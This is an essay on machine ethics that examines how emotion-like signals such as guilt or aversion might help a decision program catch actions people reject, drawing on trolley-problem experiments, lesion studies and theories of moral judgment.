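# Emotion-like components in machine moral decision-making

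## Actions that a calculation approves and people reject

Machine ethics is the attempt to build machines that take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. Designers usually give the machine either a way of adding up consequences or a list of rules. Either method can approve an action that most people would find plainly wrong. Some designers have tried to catch those cases by adding a part that works like an emotion, such as a guilt variable or an aversion to harming someone. They hope this part will react when the calculation has missed something. The design can make sense as engineering whether or not the machine feels anything.

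### The switch and the footbridge

The standard pair of examples comes from moral philosophy. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen who cannot get off the track in time. A bystander can save them by throwing a switch that turns the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. In the footbridge dilemma, the trolley is heading for the same five workmen, but there is no side track. The bystander is on a bridge over the track, beside a very large man whose body would stop the trolley. The bystander is too light to stop it by jumping, but can save the five by pushing the man off the bridge, which will kill him.

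The British philosopher Philippa Foot devised the original puzzle, in which the trolley's driver makes the choice. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander and set out the footbridge case. Everybody she had asked would let the driver turn the trolley but ruled out pushing the man.

Surveys show less agreement. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, collected answers to versions of the two cases from 6,842 people. Of those who judged the diversion, 71% called it permissible, compared with 17% of those who judged the push. The original 2007 experiment had found 89% and 11%. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, found much more support for pushing. Averaged over countries, 81% endorsed throwing the switch and 51% endorsed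 the push. Their 70,000 participants were visitors to a popular website, and those who filled in a questionnaire were mostly young, male and college-educated. They were also asked what the man on the bridge should do, whereas the other two experiments asked what was permissible. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, found high acceptance of the answers that save the most lives. Most people therefore reject the push in some samples but not in others. The gap between the cases is more consistent, since more people endorsed the switch than the push in all 42 countries.

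### Counting lives

The utilitarian criterion picks the action with the best total consequences for everyone affected. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene describe the idea behind it as improving the lives of humans and other sentient beings as much as possible, which they say can sound like common sense. The rule-based criterion allows an action if it breaks no listed prohibition and neglects no listed duty. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the difference with a woman who helps an elderly man being harassed by teenagers on the subway. Both criteria approve of her action, the utilitarian one because the pain and humiliation she spares him outweigh the teenagers' amusement, and the rule-based one because there is a duty to help people in distress.

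To run the utilitarian criterion, a machine needs a number for each outcome. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that in simple scenarios like the trolley problem designers often just use how many people survive or die. Such a program gives each available action the score

score(action) = −(number of deaths that follow)

and takes the action with the highest score. In the switch dilemma, throwing the switch scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5, so the program throws the switch. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5, so the program pushes the man. There is no bug here. The program receives the same two numbers in both cases, and whatever makes people hesitate on the bridge is not among its inputs.

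Thomson explains the difference between the two cases in terms of rights. Pushing the large man off the bridge infringes a right of his even if the trolley then misses him, whereas turning the trolley onto a side track does the workman there no wrong if it happens to miss him. Others point out that the large man's death is the means of saving the five, while the workman's death is a side effect. A designer could program either distinction by hand. That would settle the footbridge case, but the designer would have to think of the distinction beforehand.

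### Keeping every rule

A rule against pushing people into the path of vehicles would stop the program from pushing the large man, but it would not cover every similar case. Thomson also considers a version in which the man is leaning on a low handrail, and the bystander only has to wobble the handrail to make him fall. The bystander pushes nobody, yet Thomson thinks the act is no less impermissible. The rule could be amended to cover this case, but other cases would require further amendments. Tolmeijer and colleagues list several practical problems with rule-based machines: every exception makes a rule longer, rules conflict with each other, and the method assumes that somebody has worked out all the relevant rules before the machine handles its first case.

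*Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010) describes an experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his collaborators. Subjects heard about a brother and sister who have consensual sex. The siblings use highly reliable contraception, are rightly confident that it will do them no emotional harm, and can keep it private. A sensible short list of rules for a machine might forbid injury, coercion, deception and breaking promises, and the siblings break none of these rules. A utilitarian calculation also finds no harm, and presumably some pleasure. Subjects often insisted that the act was wrong anyway but could not give a general reason why, a response Haidt calls moral dumbfounding.

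A designer can add a rule against incest, but only because she already knows how people react to it. The rule will not help the system identify the next action that a calculation approves and people reject.

The subjects may have detected a wrong that the rules missed, or they may have had a strong reaction that no actual wrong justified. Caviola and Greene ask more generally whether the theory or the intuition is at fault when utilitarianism conflicts with intuition. A designer can start without an answer. A machine that works among people has some use for a flag that signals when people are likely to find an action unacceptable, however the action scores on the main criterion. Deciding how much power to give the flag is a separate and harder problem.

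### Affect, emotion and appraisal

Affect is a state or signal that marks something as good or bad to some degree. In a person, it might be unease at the thought of putting both hands on the large man's back. In a machine, it might be a number between −1 and 1 attached to each option, and calling that number "affect" does not imply that the machine feels anything. In 2010, Sinnott-Armstrong, Young and Cushman proposed the affect heuristic, a simple rule for turning affect into moral judgment, as an explanation of human moral intuitions. According to an online *Glossary* of moral psychology, the rule is to judge an act morally wrong if thinking about it makes you feel bad.

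An emotion is an affective state directed at something, such as fear of an outcome or guilt over an act. Guilt is therefore more specific than unease, because a person who feels guilty can identify what she did rather than sensing only that something is wrong.

Moral emotions are the ones tied to the interests of other people or of society. Fear for one's own safety on the bridge is an emotion but not a moral one, while anger at a stranger who pushes another stranger is. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose work gives the field one of its main cases, takes over a classification of Haidt's. As Arkin, in *Moral Emotions for Robots*, sets it out, there are four families:

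- Other-condemning: contempt, anger and disgust. A witness is angry at whoever pushed the man.
- Self-conscious: shame, embarrassment and guilt. The person who pushed him cannot forgive herself.
- Other-suffering: compassion, for instance for the five on the track.
- Other-praising: gratitude and elevation, which is the uplift people get from seeing someone else behave very well. Had the large man jumped of his own accord, the five would be grateful and the onlookers might be elevated.

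Most machines that designers have built use a small part of this list, most often guilt and compassion or empathy.

Appraisal produces an emotion by comparing an event with the agent's goals, standards and attitudes. Suppose an agent has the goal that nobody on the railway dies and a standard against using people as objects, and a man falls in front of the trolley. If he slipped, the event frustrates the goal and produces distress. If somebody else pushed him, the event also violates the standard and produces anger. If the agent pushed him, it produces guilt. Programmers like appraisal because it breaks an emotion into comparisons that a computer can carry out.

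An affective component is the part of a machine's design that computes an emotion-like signal and lets that signal influence the machine's choices. A robot that chooses by counting lives and then looks sad has only an expressive display, because the sad face does not affect its choices.

### Where the signal can enter a decision

An affective component can act earliest by helping to select the facts a program uses to score its options. For example, it can bring forward the fact that the heavy object on the bridge is a person, or that the plan requires using his body. At this stage, the component only ensures that such facts are available to the main criterion and does not make the decision, so its usefulness depends on what it responds to.

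Cushman and colleagues report Greene's hypothesis that the system behind our emotional responses cannot represent side effects, so we react to harm used as a means but not to the same harm as a by-product. If that is right, a machine that copied human reactions would also fail to react to harmful side effects. But a case of Foot's that Thomson discusses gives a reason to doubt the hypothesis. A hospital can save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but doing so will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth who cannot be moved. That death would be purely a side effect, and Thomson still finds it clear that the hospital may not proceed.

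The signal can also come after the act, as a lesson, and guilt is the natural model for this. Arkin quotes Haidt's account of guilt as a response to violating moral rules, particularly when the violation made others suffer. He uses a guilt variable in a military robot to change its later behavior so that the event that caused the guilt is less likely to recur. With this approach, the machine doesn't have to predict how people will react, but someone has to suffer from its first mistake.

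The system chooses an action after noticing and before learning, and a designer can use a flag in that choice in two ways. The flag can be a veto, which blocks the action, or a weight, which other considerations can outweigh.

### Why a veto and a weight behave differently

Greene has drawn much the same distinction within human emotion, and Cushman and colleagues build on it. Some emotions work like alarm bells, making absolute demands that are meant to cut reasoning short. Disgust at contaminated food is an example, since most people won't consider eating it on any terms. Other emotions work like a currency and can be weighed against each other. Wanting an ice cream on a hot day counts somewhat in favor of buying one, and wanting to stay slim counts somewhat against it. On this view, the revulsion at pushing the man is an alarm bell, while the reasoning that favors saving the five weighs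 harms against each other, so that one death counts a fifth as much as five.

The program that counts lives could also flag the push, and the flag could act as a veto or a weight. With a veto, the program removes pushing from the options and picks the best of what remains. With a weight, it subtracts a fixed penalty from the score of pushing, say 6, as though the push killed six more people. Pushing then scores −1 − 6 = −7, and doing nothing scores minus the number of people on the track.

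| People on the track | Count alone | Count with a weight of 6 | Count with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | push | do not push | do not push |
| 7 | push | tie | do not push |
| 8 | push | push | do not push |
| 1,000 | push | push | do not push |

With five people on the track, the weighted program and the program with the veto make the same decision. With eight, the weighted program pushes and the other does not. A larger penalty raises the number of people at which the weighted program pushes, but for any finite penalty there is such a number. The designer therefore has to decide how many lives a unit of guilt or aversion is worth. A veto doesn't require that exchange rate, but it does require a threshold, the signal level at which it blocks the action. Near that threshold, a very small change in the signal can reverse the decision.

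A weight and a veto also fail in different ways. If the flag is a false alarm, a weight does harm only when the options were fairly close, while a veto can block an action no matter how much good it would do. If the flag is correct but the forecast of benefits is inflated, the weight fails, because a large enough imaginary benefit outweighs any penalty. A veto also fails to settle the choice when every option triggers it. People may also find it unacceptable to stand by while five people die, and a machine barred from both acting and standing by needs another rule to choose between them.

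Thomson's discussion of rights suggests that neither a veto nor a weight is adequate alone. She accepts the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's slogan that rights trump utilities, meaning that maximizing utility is not enough to justify infringing a right, which sounds like a veto. She also imagines that the bystander can reach the switch only by crossing the workman's land without permission, or can throw it only by using his nailfile. These acts infringe the workman's rights too, but she agrees, a little reluctantly, with those who think the bystander may proceed because such rights are trivial. The strength of the right therefore matters, and a weight can express strength. Human alarm bells are not perfect vetoes either. Cushman and colleagues say that people can override them with substantial effort, and about half of Awad's participants endorsed the push, so either no alarm went off in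 them or they overrode it.

### Three questions for each design

Designers have built affective components in very different ways, and three questions make them comparable.

The designer might compute the signal from physical facts about the event, ratings that the designer typed in, or a model trained on human judgments. A signal computed from the number of deaths can add little to a program that already counts deaths.

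The signal may steer attention, block an action, shift a score or alter later behavior. In some designs, it changes only what the machine displays.

Tolmeijer and colleagues sort the evaluations in their survey by type. Some designers compare the machine's output with the judgments of experts or lay people, or with the law. Others prove formally that the program meets its specification, offer a few example scenarios, or do no evaluation at all. Acting morally has no standard comparable to a thermostat's set temperature, but designers can test the narrower claim that a component detects what people reject. A simulation in which guilt rises whenever the programmer has told it to rise tests only the code. To test the claim, designers could give the component cases that were not used to build it and compare its flags with people's answers. They would have to specify which people, since Awad and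 colleagues found that answers to the footbridge dilemma vary a good deal between countries.

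## The footbridge experiments: does emotion cause the refusal?

Designers who give a machine an affective component usually assume that emotion stops people from pushing the large man. This causal claim could be false even if everyone who refuses feels terrible at the thought of pushing. People might first judge the push wrong and then feel bad about it, in which case a designer who copies the feeling is copying a by-product of the judgment.

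### Brain scans and slow answers

Greene and colleagues (2001), in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, proposed that people answer the two cases differently because the thought of pushing someone to his death engages their emotions more than the thought of hitting a switch. To test this more broadly, they used 60 dilemmas, some moral and some non-moral, such as whether to take the bus or the train. They classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the proposed act could be expected to cause serious bodily harm, the harm would fall on a particular person or group, and it would not result from diverting an existing threat onto someone else. Pushing the man meets all three conditions. Throwing the switch fails the third, because it diverts a trolley that was already going to kill somebody.

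Nine undergraduates answered the dilemmas in a scanner that tracks brain activity, and another nine did so in a second experiment. The personal dilemmas produced more activity than the others in three areas that earlier research had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. Both groups were very small, although most of the pattern held up in the second. The scans also show only that emotion-related activity accompanies the personal dilemmas, so they cannot establish whether the emotion comes before or after the judgment.

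The second experiment therefore also measured reaction times. People are slow to name the ink color of the word "red" printed in green, because reading the word interferes with the answer. If an automatic emotion opposes the push, people who approve of the push anyway should be slow for a similar reason. In the personal dilemmas, answers of "appropriate" did take longer than answers of "inappropriate", and the other dilemmas showed no such difference. Unpopular answers might always be slow, so the experimenters added cases in which most people approve of the harmful act, such as smothering a crying baby whose noise would lead enemy soldiers to a hidden group. Approval was still slow in these cases.

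Greene's own team later called this reaction-time evidence inconclusive, and a group led by McGuire reanalyzed it. In his reply, *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene maintained that a substantial body of research supports the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which he had developed by then. According to this theory, automatic emotional responses drive the judgments typical of an ethics of duties and rights, while controlled reasoning drives the judgments typical of utilitarianism. The claim about controlled reasoning came from a 2004 imaging experiment, in which brain regions associated with abstract reasoning and control were more active when people approved of a harmful act in a difficult personal dilemma.

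Another problem is that all the personal dilemmas in the standard set appear to involve physical harm, but only half of the impersonal ones do, according to *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?*. Some of the difference in the scans may therefore reflect bodily injury in general. That would not explain the difference between the trolley cases, because somebody dies in both.

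### Patients with a damaged emotional response

A better test of cause is to find people who lack the emotion and see whether they still refuse. Koenigs, Young and colleagues did this in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007). They studied six patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain. All six had abnormally weak skin responses to pictures of things like mutilations and disasters. Interviews and relatives' reports also showed that the patients had lost much of their empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Their intelligence was generally intact, and earlier research had found that such patients still know the social and moral rules.

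The experimenters set out the rival predictions beforehand. If emotion drives the judgment, the patients should approve of harmful acts more often than usual in the personal dilemmas and answer the rest normally. If emotion only follows the judgment, they should answer everything normally.

The patients' answers matched the first prediction. On 21 personal dilemmas, their odds of approving were 2.8 times those of twelve healthy people and 3.3 times those of twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The groups did not differ significantly on 11 impersonal dilemmas and 18 non-moral ones. With so few patients, the comparison with the healthy group only just reached significance (p = 0.04), but the direction of the difference was consistent.

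The extra approvals came entirely from one kind of personal dilemma. In eight of the 21, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, every patient and nearly everyone in the comparison groups refused. In the other thirteen, such as smothering a baby to save several people, the harm brought a substantial benefit, and the patients approved more often than either comparison group in every case. Healthy raters found the two kinds about equally emotional. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit norms, one against harming people and one in favor of the greatest total welfare. Both norms rule out abandoning the baby, but they conflict over smothering it.

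A machine with a list of prohibitions and a way of counting lives is in a rather similar position. If the analogy holds, it would pass tests on obvious wrongs, so those tests would reveal very little about what it lacks. The useful tests are those where breaking a prohibition would bring a large benefit.

It is less clear how far the patients' answers depend on missing emotion. Earlier work had found that they reject unfair offers of money unusually often, apparently out of anger, so they are not simply unemotional. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, say that nobody has established what the region does in these dilemmas, and they propose that it regulates emotions. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of lesion studies, reports that patients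 with this damage also tend to ignore intentions and judge acts by their outcomes, so they misjudge both failed attempts to harm and accidents. This is a bigger problem for the emotion explanation, because somebody who ignores intentions might well see little difference between the switch and the footbridge even if their emotions were intact.

Patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, offer some support for the emotional reading. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that these patients approved of the utilitarian option less often than controls and had stronger skin responses during the task. Patients with ventromedial damage have weaker skin responses than normal and refuse less often. If emotion helps cause refusal, we would expect arousal and refusal to change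 in the same direction, as they do in both groups, but the same pattern could appear if arousal followed the judgment.

The newest imaging evidence complicates the role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. In *Neural Correlates of Moral Judgment in Dilemma Versus Non‐Dilemma Contexts*, Fu, Song and colleagues (2026) pooled 50 imaging papers, 22 on dilemmas and 28 on simpler moral judgments, many of them about plain transgressions. Part of the region was more consistently active in the simpler tasks than in dilemmas. Yet Koenigs's patients answered normally about plain wrongs. Dilemmas more consistently engaged areas associated with handling conflict and with working out other people's beliefs and intentions. The two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. For example, participants usually say what they would do themselves in dilemmas, but answer questions about somebody else in the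 simpler tasks. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of the conflict, but it does give a reason to take the reading about intentions seriously.

### Stabbing a man with a rubber knife

If emotion does cause the refusal, a designer needs to know what the emotion responds to. The obvious candidate is the victim's suffering, but people might also be averse to the act itself, even when they know nobody will suffer.

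In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012) tested this by asking people to commit pretend violence. One group smashed a hammer onto an experimenter's shin (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), brought a rock down on a rubber hand, fired a disabled handgun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat and smacked a lifelike doll against a table. A second group watched somebody else do these things. A third made similar but nonviolent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail or slicing a cardboard loaf. The experimenters told all the participants that everything was pretend and measured how much their blood vessels constricted, a sign of stress.

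Before the act, the stress measure rose by an average of 75 among people about to perform the violence, 34 among those about to watch it and 29 among those about to do something harmless. The gap between performing and watching was already there in the first minute of contemplation. People who cared only about outcomes would be expected to find the two equally unpleasant, because the victim fares the same either way. Both groups reported feeling about equally bad, so questionnaire answers alone would not have revealed the difference.

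The link between this bodily reaction and moral judgment is weaker. In a separate experiment, people whose vessels constricted more during stressful mental arithmetic gave lower ratings to pushing someone off an overloaded lifeboat (r = −0.31, 51 people). This correlation accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings, and it disappeared when the same people answered yes or no. Participants in the pretend-violence experiment also judged five dilemmas afterwards. Those with stronger stress reactions again approved less, but on average those who had "shot" a man judged no differently from those who had sliced the loaf, even though the two tasks produced different levels of stress. These results are good evidence that people have an aversion to violent acts, but much weaker evidence that this aversion determines what they call wrong.

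Miller and Cushman (2013) nevertheless argue in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You* that such aversions strongly influence moral judgment, including the condemnation of others. In their view, observers condemn the person who pushes partly because they would hate to push someone themselves.

### A value stored on the act

Fiery Cushman and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett each explained this aversion in 2013 with ideas from reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward and punishment. An agent can predict an action's results and evaluate them, or it can keep a running score for that kind of action, based on how badly it has turned out in the past, and consult the score without considering the results. Using the score is quicker and takes less effort, but it is less flexible, and the score can be badly out of date.

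Suppose a child pushes another child, who cries, and the experience is worth −10 to the one who pushed. A simple learning rule moves the stored value of pushing halfway toward each new experience:

new value = old value + 0.5 × (−10 − old value)

The value of pushing people starts at 0 and falls to −5 after one such experience, −7.5 after two and −8.75 after three. Throwing switches has mostly turned lights on and off, so its stored value stays at 0. Years later, the child is standing on the bridge. We can assume that each death counts as −1 in the outcome calculation and that the agent adds the outcome value to the stored value, which is the simplest way to combine them.

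| Option | Value of the outcome | Stored value of the act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −8.75 | −9.75 |
| Drop him through a trapdoor with a button | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Turn the trolley with the switch | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 | −5 |

The agent throws the switch and refuses to push. All the numbers are invented, but the arithmetic reproduces much of what the experiments found. The rubber knife is unpleasant to use because the stored value doesn't depend on what the knife is made of. An agent that gave the stored value only 40% of its weight would score pushing at −4.5 and go ahead, much as the patients with ventromedial damage were inclined to. The aversion in this example can be outweighed, so even the original agent would push if there were ten people on the track.

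The bottom three rows also show that aversion can miss a serious harm. The agent has no aversion to the trapdoor, although the man dies in the same way and for the same purpose. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing a torture order or pressing the button that releases a bomb may cause no aversion, because those movements don't resemble the ones people have learned to associate with a victim's distress.

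The account also doesn't explain how actions are sorted into kinds. People push swings, doors and strollers without distress, and they will push a child out of the path of a car. The stored value of "pushing" depends on which past actions count as the same action as this one, so the sorting has to happen before the value can be looked up.

### Muscles and intentions

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested the trapdoor prediction fairly directly in *Pushing Moral Buttons*. They gave people four versions of the footbridge dilemma, in which a bystander could push a workman with a heavy backpack by hand, push him with a pole, drop him through a trapdoor with a nearby switch, or drop him with a distant switch. Neither touching the victim nor standing near him made a significant difference to how acceptable people found the act. But people judged pushing with the pole worse than using the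 nearby switch, by a modest 0.4 of a standard deviation. The researchers call the relevant feature personal force, which is present when the force that directly strikes the victim comes from the agent's own muscles.

The same thing happened in a story about a speedboat that can save five people from drowning only if a passenger who cannot swim goes overboard. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), people gave 2.3 to shoving him out, whether by hand or with an oar, and 3.3 to accelerating so that he tumbles off the back.

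In another experiment, Joe could save the five by running across a narrow footbridge to reach a switch. In one version he would collide with a man and knock him to his death. In the other he had to push the man aside to get past. Joe's muscle power kills the man in both versions, yet people rated the collision as acceptable as two cases in which Joe diverts the trolley, and rated the push less acceptable. The researchers concluded that personal force makes an act seem worse only when the agent uses it intentionally, as a means to his goal. Other researchers later repeated these experiments in 45 countries and found the effect of personal force in every cultural cluster they examined, but could not settle whether it depends on intention in the Eastern and Southern clusters.

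A stored aversion to pushing can explain responses to the collision case, because Joe runs into the man without pushing him. It has more trouble explaining the same paper's reanalysis of 19 older dilemmas, rated on the same kind of seven-point scale. Where the agent used no personal force, ratings averaged 3.6 for harm as a means and 4.3 for harm as a side effect. An aversion to certain movements cannot explain this statistically significant difference, so people must be keeping track of what the agent is trying to do. Greene and colleagues suggest that some part of the mind monitors plans for action and rejects any plan whose goal includes harming someone by direct force.

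### Judging first and feeling afterwards

The legal scholar John Mikhail argues that moral judgment depends mainly on the analysis of plans. He compares it to grammar. A speaker can tell at once that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule, and Mikhail argues that people judging the footbridge case likewise apply principles they aren't aware of. The mind first works out the structure of the act, including who caused what, what the agent wanted, and which steps were means and which were side effects. It then checks that structure against prohibitions much like those in criminal law, such as the one against intentional battery. This check produces the verdict, and the emotion can follow from the verdict.

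The central step is to test whether harming the victim is a means of saving the five or a side effect. The test is simple enough to write as a program, which would remove the victim from the story and check whether the plan still works. In the switch dilemma it does, because the trolley turns onto an empty track and the five survive, but on the footbridge it fails because nothing stops the trolley.

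A variant of Thomson's challenges this account. The side track loops back to the main track just before the five, and the trolley will stop only because it hits the one man standing on the loop. His body is a means, as on the footbridge, but Greene's 2001 paper reports that most people still approve of turning the trolley. Mikhail's experiments found that people judge this case more harshly than one in which a heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley. Greene and colleagues found no such difference. They attribute the earlier result to wording, because the older text called the victim a "heavy object" in only one version. Their reanalysis of the 19 dilemmas still shows some effect of intention even without personal force. The evidence so far fits the view that an analysis of means and ends always has some influence on people's judgments, and a much stronger one when the harm involves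 personal force.

Something like Mikhail's first stage must exist on any account, because people have to recognize that a man is being pushed before the push can horrify them. The two sides dispute whether that horror is a necessary step between recognition and verdict. The lesion study is the best evidence that it is, and the finding that these patients neglect intentions is the best reason to doubt that reading.

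### Bad smells and severe judgments

Researchers can separate the effect of emotion from that of analysis by adding emotion unrelated to the case. Integral affect is caused by the act being judged, like horror at the push, while incidental affect comes from something else, like a foul smell in the room. A smell doesn't change the analysis of cause and intention, so if it makes people judge an act more harshly, the harsher judgment must come from the feeling.

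Psychologists ran many experiments of this kind with disgust. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, collected every one they could find, published or not. Across 50 effects, disgust made judgments harsher by a tiny average of 0.11 standard deviations, with the largest effects from tastes and smells. Experiments with positive results also seemed more likely to have been published, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to −0.01. Landy and Goodwin regard even the uncorrected figure as an upper bound, because many of the experiments had other flaws.

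People who are easily disgusted do tend to make stricter moral judgments. In *Specificity Versus Generality*, Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023) estimated the average correlation at 0.23, using data from 72,443 people. But strictness could be causing the disgust. Landy and Goodwin suggest that strict people may pay more attention to other people's poor hygiene, and so be disgusted more often.

These results count against the strongest claims about emotion, on which any bad feeling will tip a moral judgment. They count much less against the claim about the footbridge, which concerns horror caused by the push itself. People may simply be good at telling that a smell has nothing to do with the morality of an act. For designers, the disgust experiments show fairly clearly that a general "mood" variable that makes a machine stricter whenever something unpleasant has happened would not reproduce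 anything psychologists have reliably found in people.

### Are there two systems at all?

Constructionist psychologists reject the assumption, underlying the debate so far, that emotion and reasoning are separate things that can compete. They think the brain assembles emotions out of general-purpose processes such as memory, attention and bodily sensation, and has no distinct emotional system that could oppose a rational one.

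Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, raise a similar doubt for a different reason. Many of the brain areas in Greene's experiments take part in many different tasks, so researchers who infer emotion from activity in those areas are relying on poor evidence. The 2004 experiment even found that activity in an area associated with emotion predicted utilitarian answers, and Greene's team accepted that this challenged an overly simple division between the two systems.

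Their main complaint is about how researchers label answers. Researchers who call "push" the utilitarian answer and "don't push" the emotional one assume that people use only these two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same answer, and that nobody makes mistakes. Suppose half the participants choose each option. The usual interpretation is that half reasoned about consequences and half did not. But the same split would appear if everybody answered at random, or if everybody tried to save the most lives and got it wrong half the time. An experiment that labels answers this way therefore cannot test whether the two processes exist.

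The criticism weakens the lesion study less than the scans, because people with one kind of brain damage gave more of one answer than people without it, whatever the answers are called. But it is a problem for anyone hoping to implement dual-process theory in software. Quinlan and Cohen note that the theory has never specified how the two processes compete, whether they run in parallel or in sequence, or when the emotional one becomes active. A programmer would have to invent these details.

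### Copying the reaction or copying the analysis

A designer who thinks emotion causes the refusal can try to copy the emotion, for example by training a machine to store aversions to kinds of action. A designer who sides with Mikhail can skip the emotion and program the analysis that triggers it. The two designs would flag different things. The table below compares a stored aversion to pushing and other violent movements with the test of whether the plan would still work without the victim. The ratings come from Greene and colleagues and the stress result from Cushman and colleagues.

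| Case | Stored aversion | Means test | How people responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man off the bridge by hand or with a pole | flag | flag | less acceptable than the trapdoor |
| Drop him through a trapdoor | no flag | flag | about 5 on a nine-point scale |
| Turn the trolley onto the loop | no flag | flag | more acceptable than pushing a man aside |
| Push a man aside to reach the switch | flag | no flag | about 5 on a nine-point scale |
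| Knock a man off while running to the switch | no flag | no flag | about as acceptable as the loop |
| Fire a disabled gun at a willing actor | flag | no flag | bodily stress |

Neither design matches people very well. The stored aversion doesn't flag the trapdoor, which people rate about as low as pushing a man aside. The means test does flag the trapdoor, but it also flags the loop, and it doesn't flag the push on the way to the switch, because that plan would work just as well if the man weren't there. It is also unclear what the test should count as intended harm. Joe could say that he only meant to use the workman's body to stop the trolley, and that the death was an unfortunate side effect. Greene and colleagues acknowledge the problem and call for a theory of how people divide an event into intended parts.

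Personal force is especially hard to define for a machine, which has no muscles. A designer could count the force of a robot's arm, but then a program that acts by sending commands would never trigger the flag, however many people it harmed. If any command that leads to harm counted, pulling the switch would also trigger the flag, though most people accept it. If the flag is meant to predict what people will reject, it should include personal force, even though Greene and colleagues consider it an embarrassing basis for a moral principle. Predicting the reaction doesn't establish whether a reaction so sensitive to muscular force should be trusted, and the 2001 paper says that its conclusions describe people's judgments without showing any of them to be right.

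The two designs also differ on harmless wrongs. The means test does not flag the brother and sister's plan in Haidt's experiment, because the plan harms nobody. Only a copy of the reaction could flag it, and the copy would have to learn the aversion from people who condemn the act, since there is no victim whose distress it could learn from.

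## What people reject, and what they reject from a machine

A designer who wants to copy the human reaction has to know what triggers it. Violent pushing triggered it in the footbridge experiments, but people also condemn theft, disloyalty and consensual incest, none of which requires force. Psychologists disagree about whether these reactions have a common cause. The designer also has to know whether people react differently when a machine does the act, as they often do.

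### Perceived harm

*The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (Schein and Gray, 2018) begins with a man who intentionally "gished" a little girl, who cried. "Gish" is not a word, but readers condemn him at once. Schein and Gray think readers respond to the structure of the event, in which someone acts on purpose and someone vulnerable seems to suffer as a result. According to dyadic morality, people judge an act immoral to the extent that they see an intentional agent harming a vulnerable victim. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) had already proposed such a mental template in *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, though Schein and Gray concede that the early claims went beyond the evidence.

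In the 2018 version of Schein and Gray's theory, people condemn an act as immoral when it breaks a norm, provokes negative affect and seems harmful. An adult who spits in his soup at a restaurant before eating it breaks a norm and disgusts the other diners. Schein and Gray say his act still falls short of a moral wrong, and they think this is because it doesn't seem harmful. If they are right, a machine that flagged as immoral whatever people find unpleasant would raise many false alarms.

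People perceive more harm when the agent seems more able to think and plan, the victim seems more able to suffer, and the causal link between them is clearer. They strongly condemn a chief executive who hits a two-year-old across the face, but not a one-year-old who squashes an ant. The causal link explains why people think it is worse to poison an allergic opponent by recommending a salad with peanuts than to keep quiet while he orders it himself.

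A programmer who tried to estimate these quantities for each option would be estimating perceptions, which differ from person to person. Schein and Gray describe two turkey farmers. One keeps his birds in tiny cages with their beaks seared off and sees no harm in it, while the other believes his birds have rich mental lives and abhors the idea of hurting them. Similarly, Haidt's story about the brother and sister contains no harm as written, but Schein and Gray report that participants see substantial harm in such "harmless" wrongs. A program that checks only for injuries will miss harm to a family or an immortal soul. To predict condemnation, it needs a model of what the people around it believe can be harmed.

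This flexibility also makes the theory hard to test. Schein and Gray hold that seeing harm makes an act seem wrong and that thinking an act wrong makes people see harm, so a correlation between ratings of harm and wrongness cannot show which came first. If harm includes spiritual defilement, it is hard to think of a condemned act that would count against the theory. A designer who only wants predictions can accept this, but has reason to be wary of harm ratings from people who have already condemned the act, since those ratings may only restate the condemnation.

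The affect in the theory need not be a bodily reaction. Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022) distinguish bodily arousal from an appraisal, such as rating something disgusting, in *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*. They gave some participants propranolol, a drug that dampens bodily arousal, and found that it did not directly change moral judgments. This is mildly encouraging for machine ethics, because a program has no bodily arousal but can compute an appraisal.

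### One template or several foundations

Moral foundations theory, which Haidt developed with Jesse Graham and others, starts from the variety of things people condemn. It originally listed five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each is supposed to be a partly separate sensitivity with its own triggers. Cruelty to a child violates care, and betraying one's country violates loyalty. Incest between siblings violates purity, so people can condemn it without first finding a victim.

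Researchers measure the moral foundations with a questionnaire in which people rate how far they agree with moral statements or how relevant various considerations are to them. Mohammad Atari and colleagues published a revised version in 2023, based on data from 25 populations, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Suppose a machine has to divide a reward between two railway workers who stopped a runaway trolley, one by working all night and the other by helping for ten minutes. Dividing it equally satisfies equality but violates proportionality, and dividing it by effort does the opposite. A component with a single "unfairness" signal would have to favor one principle over the other, even if nobody had decided that it should.

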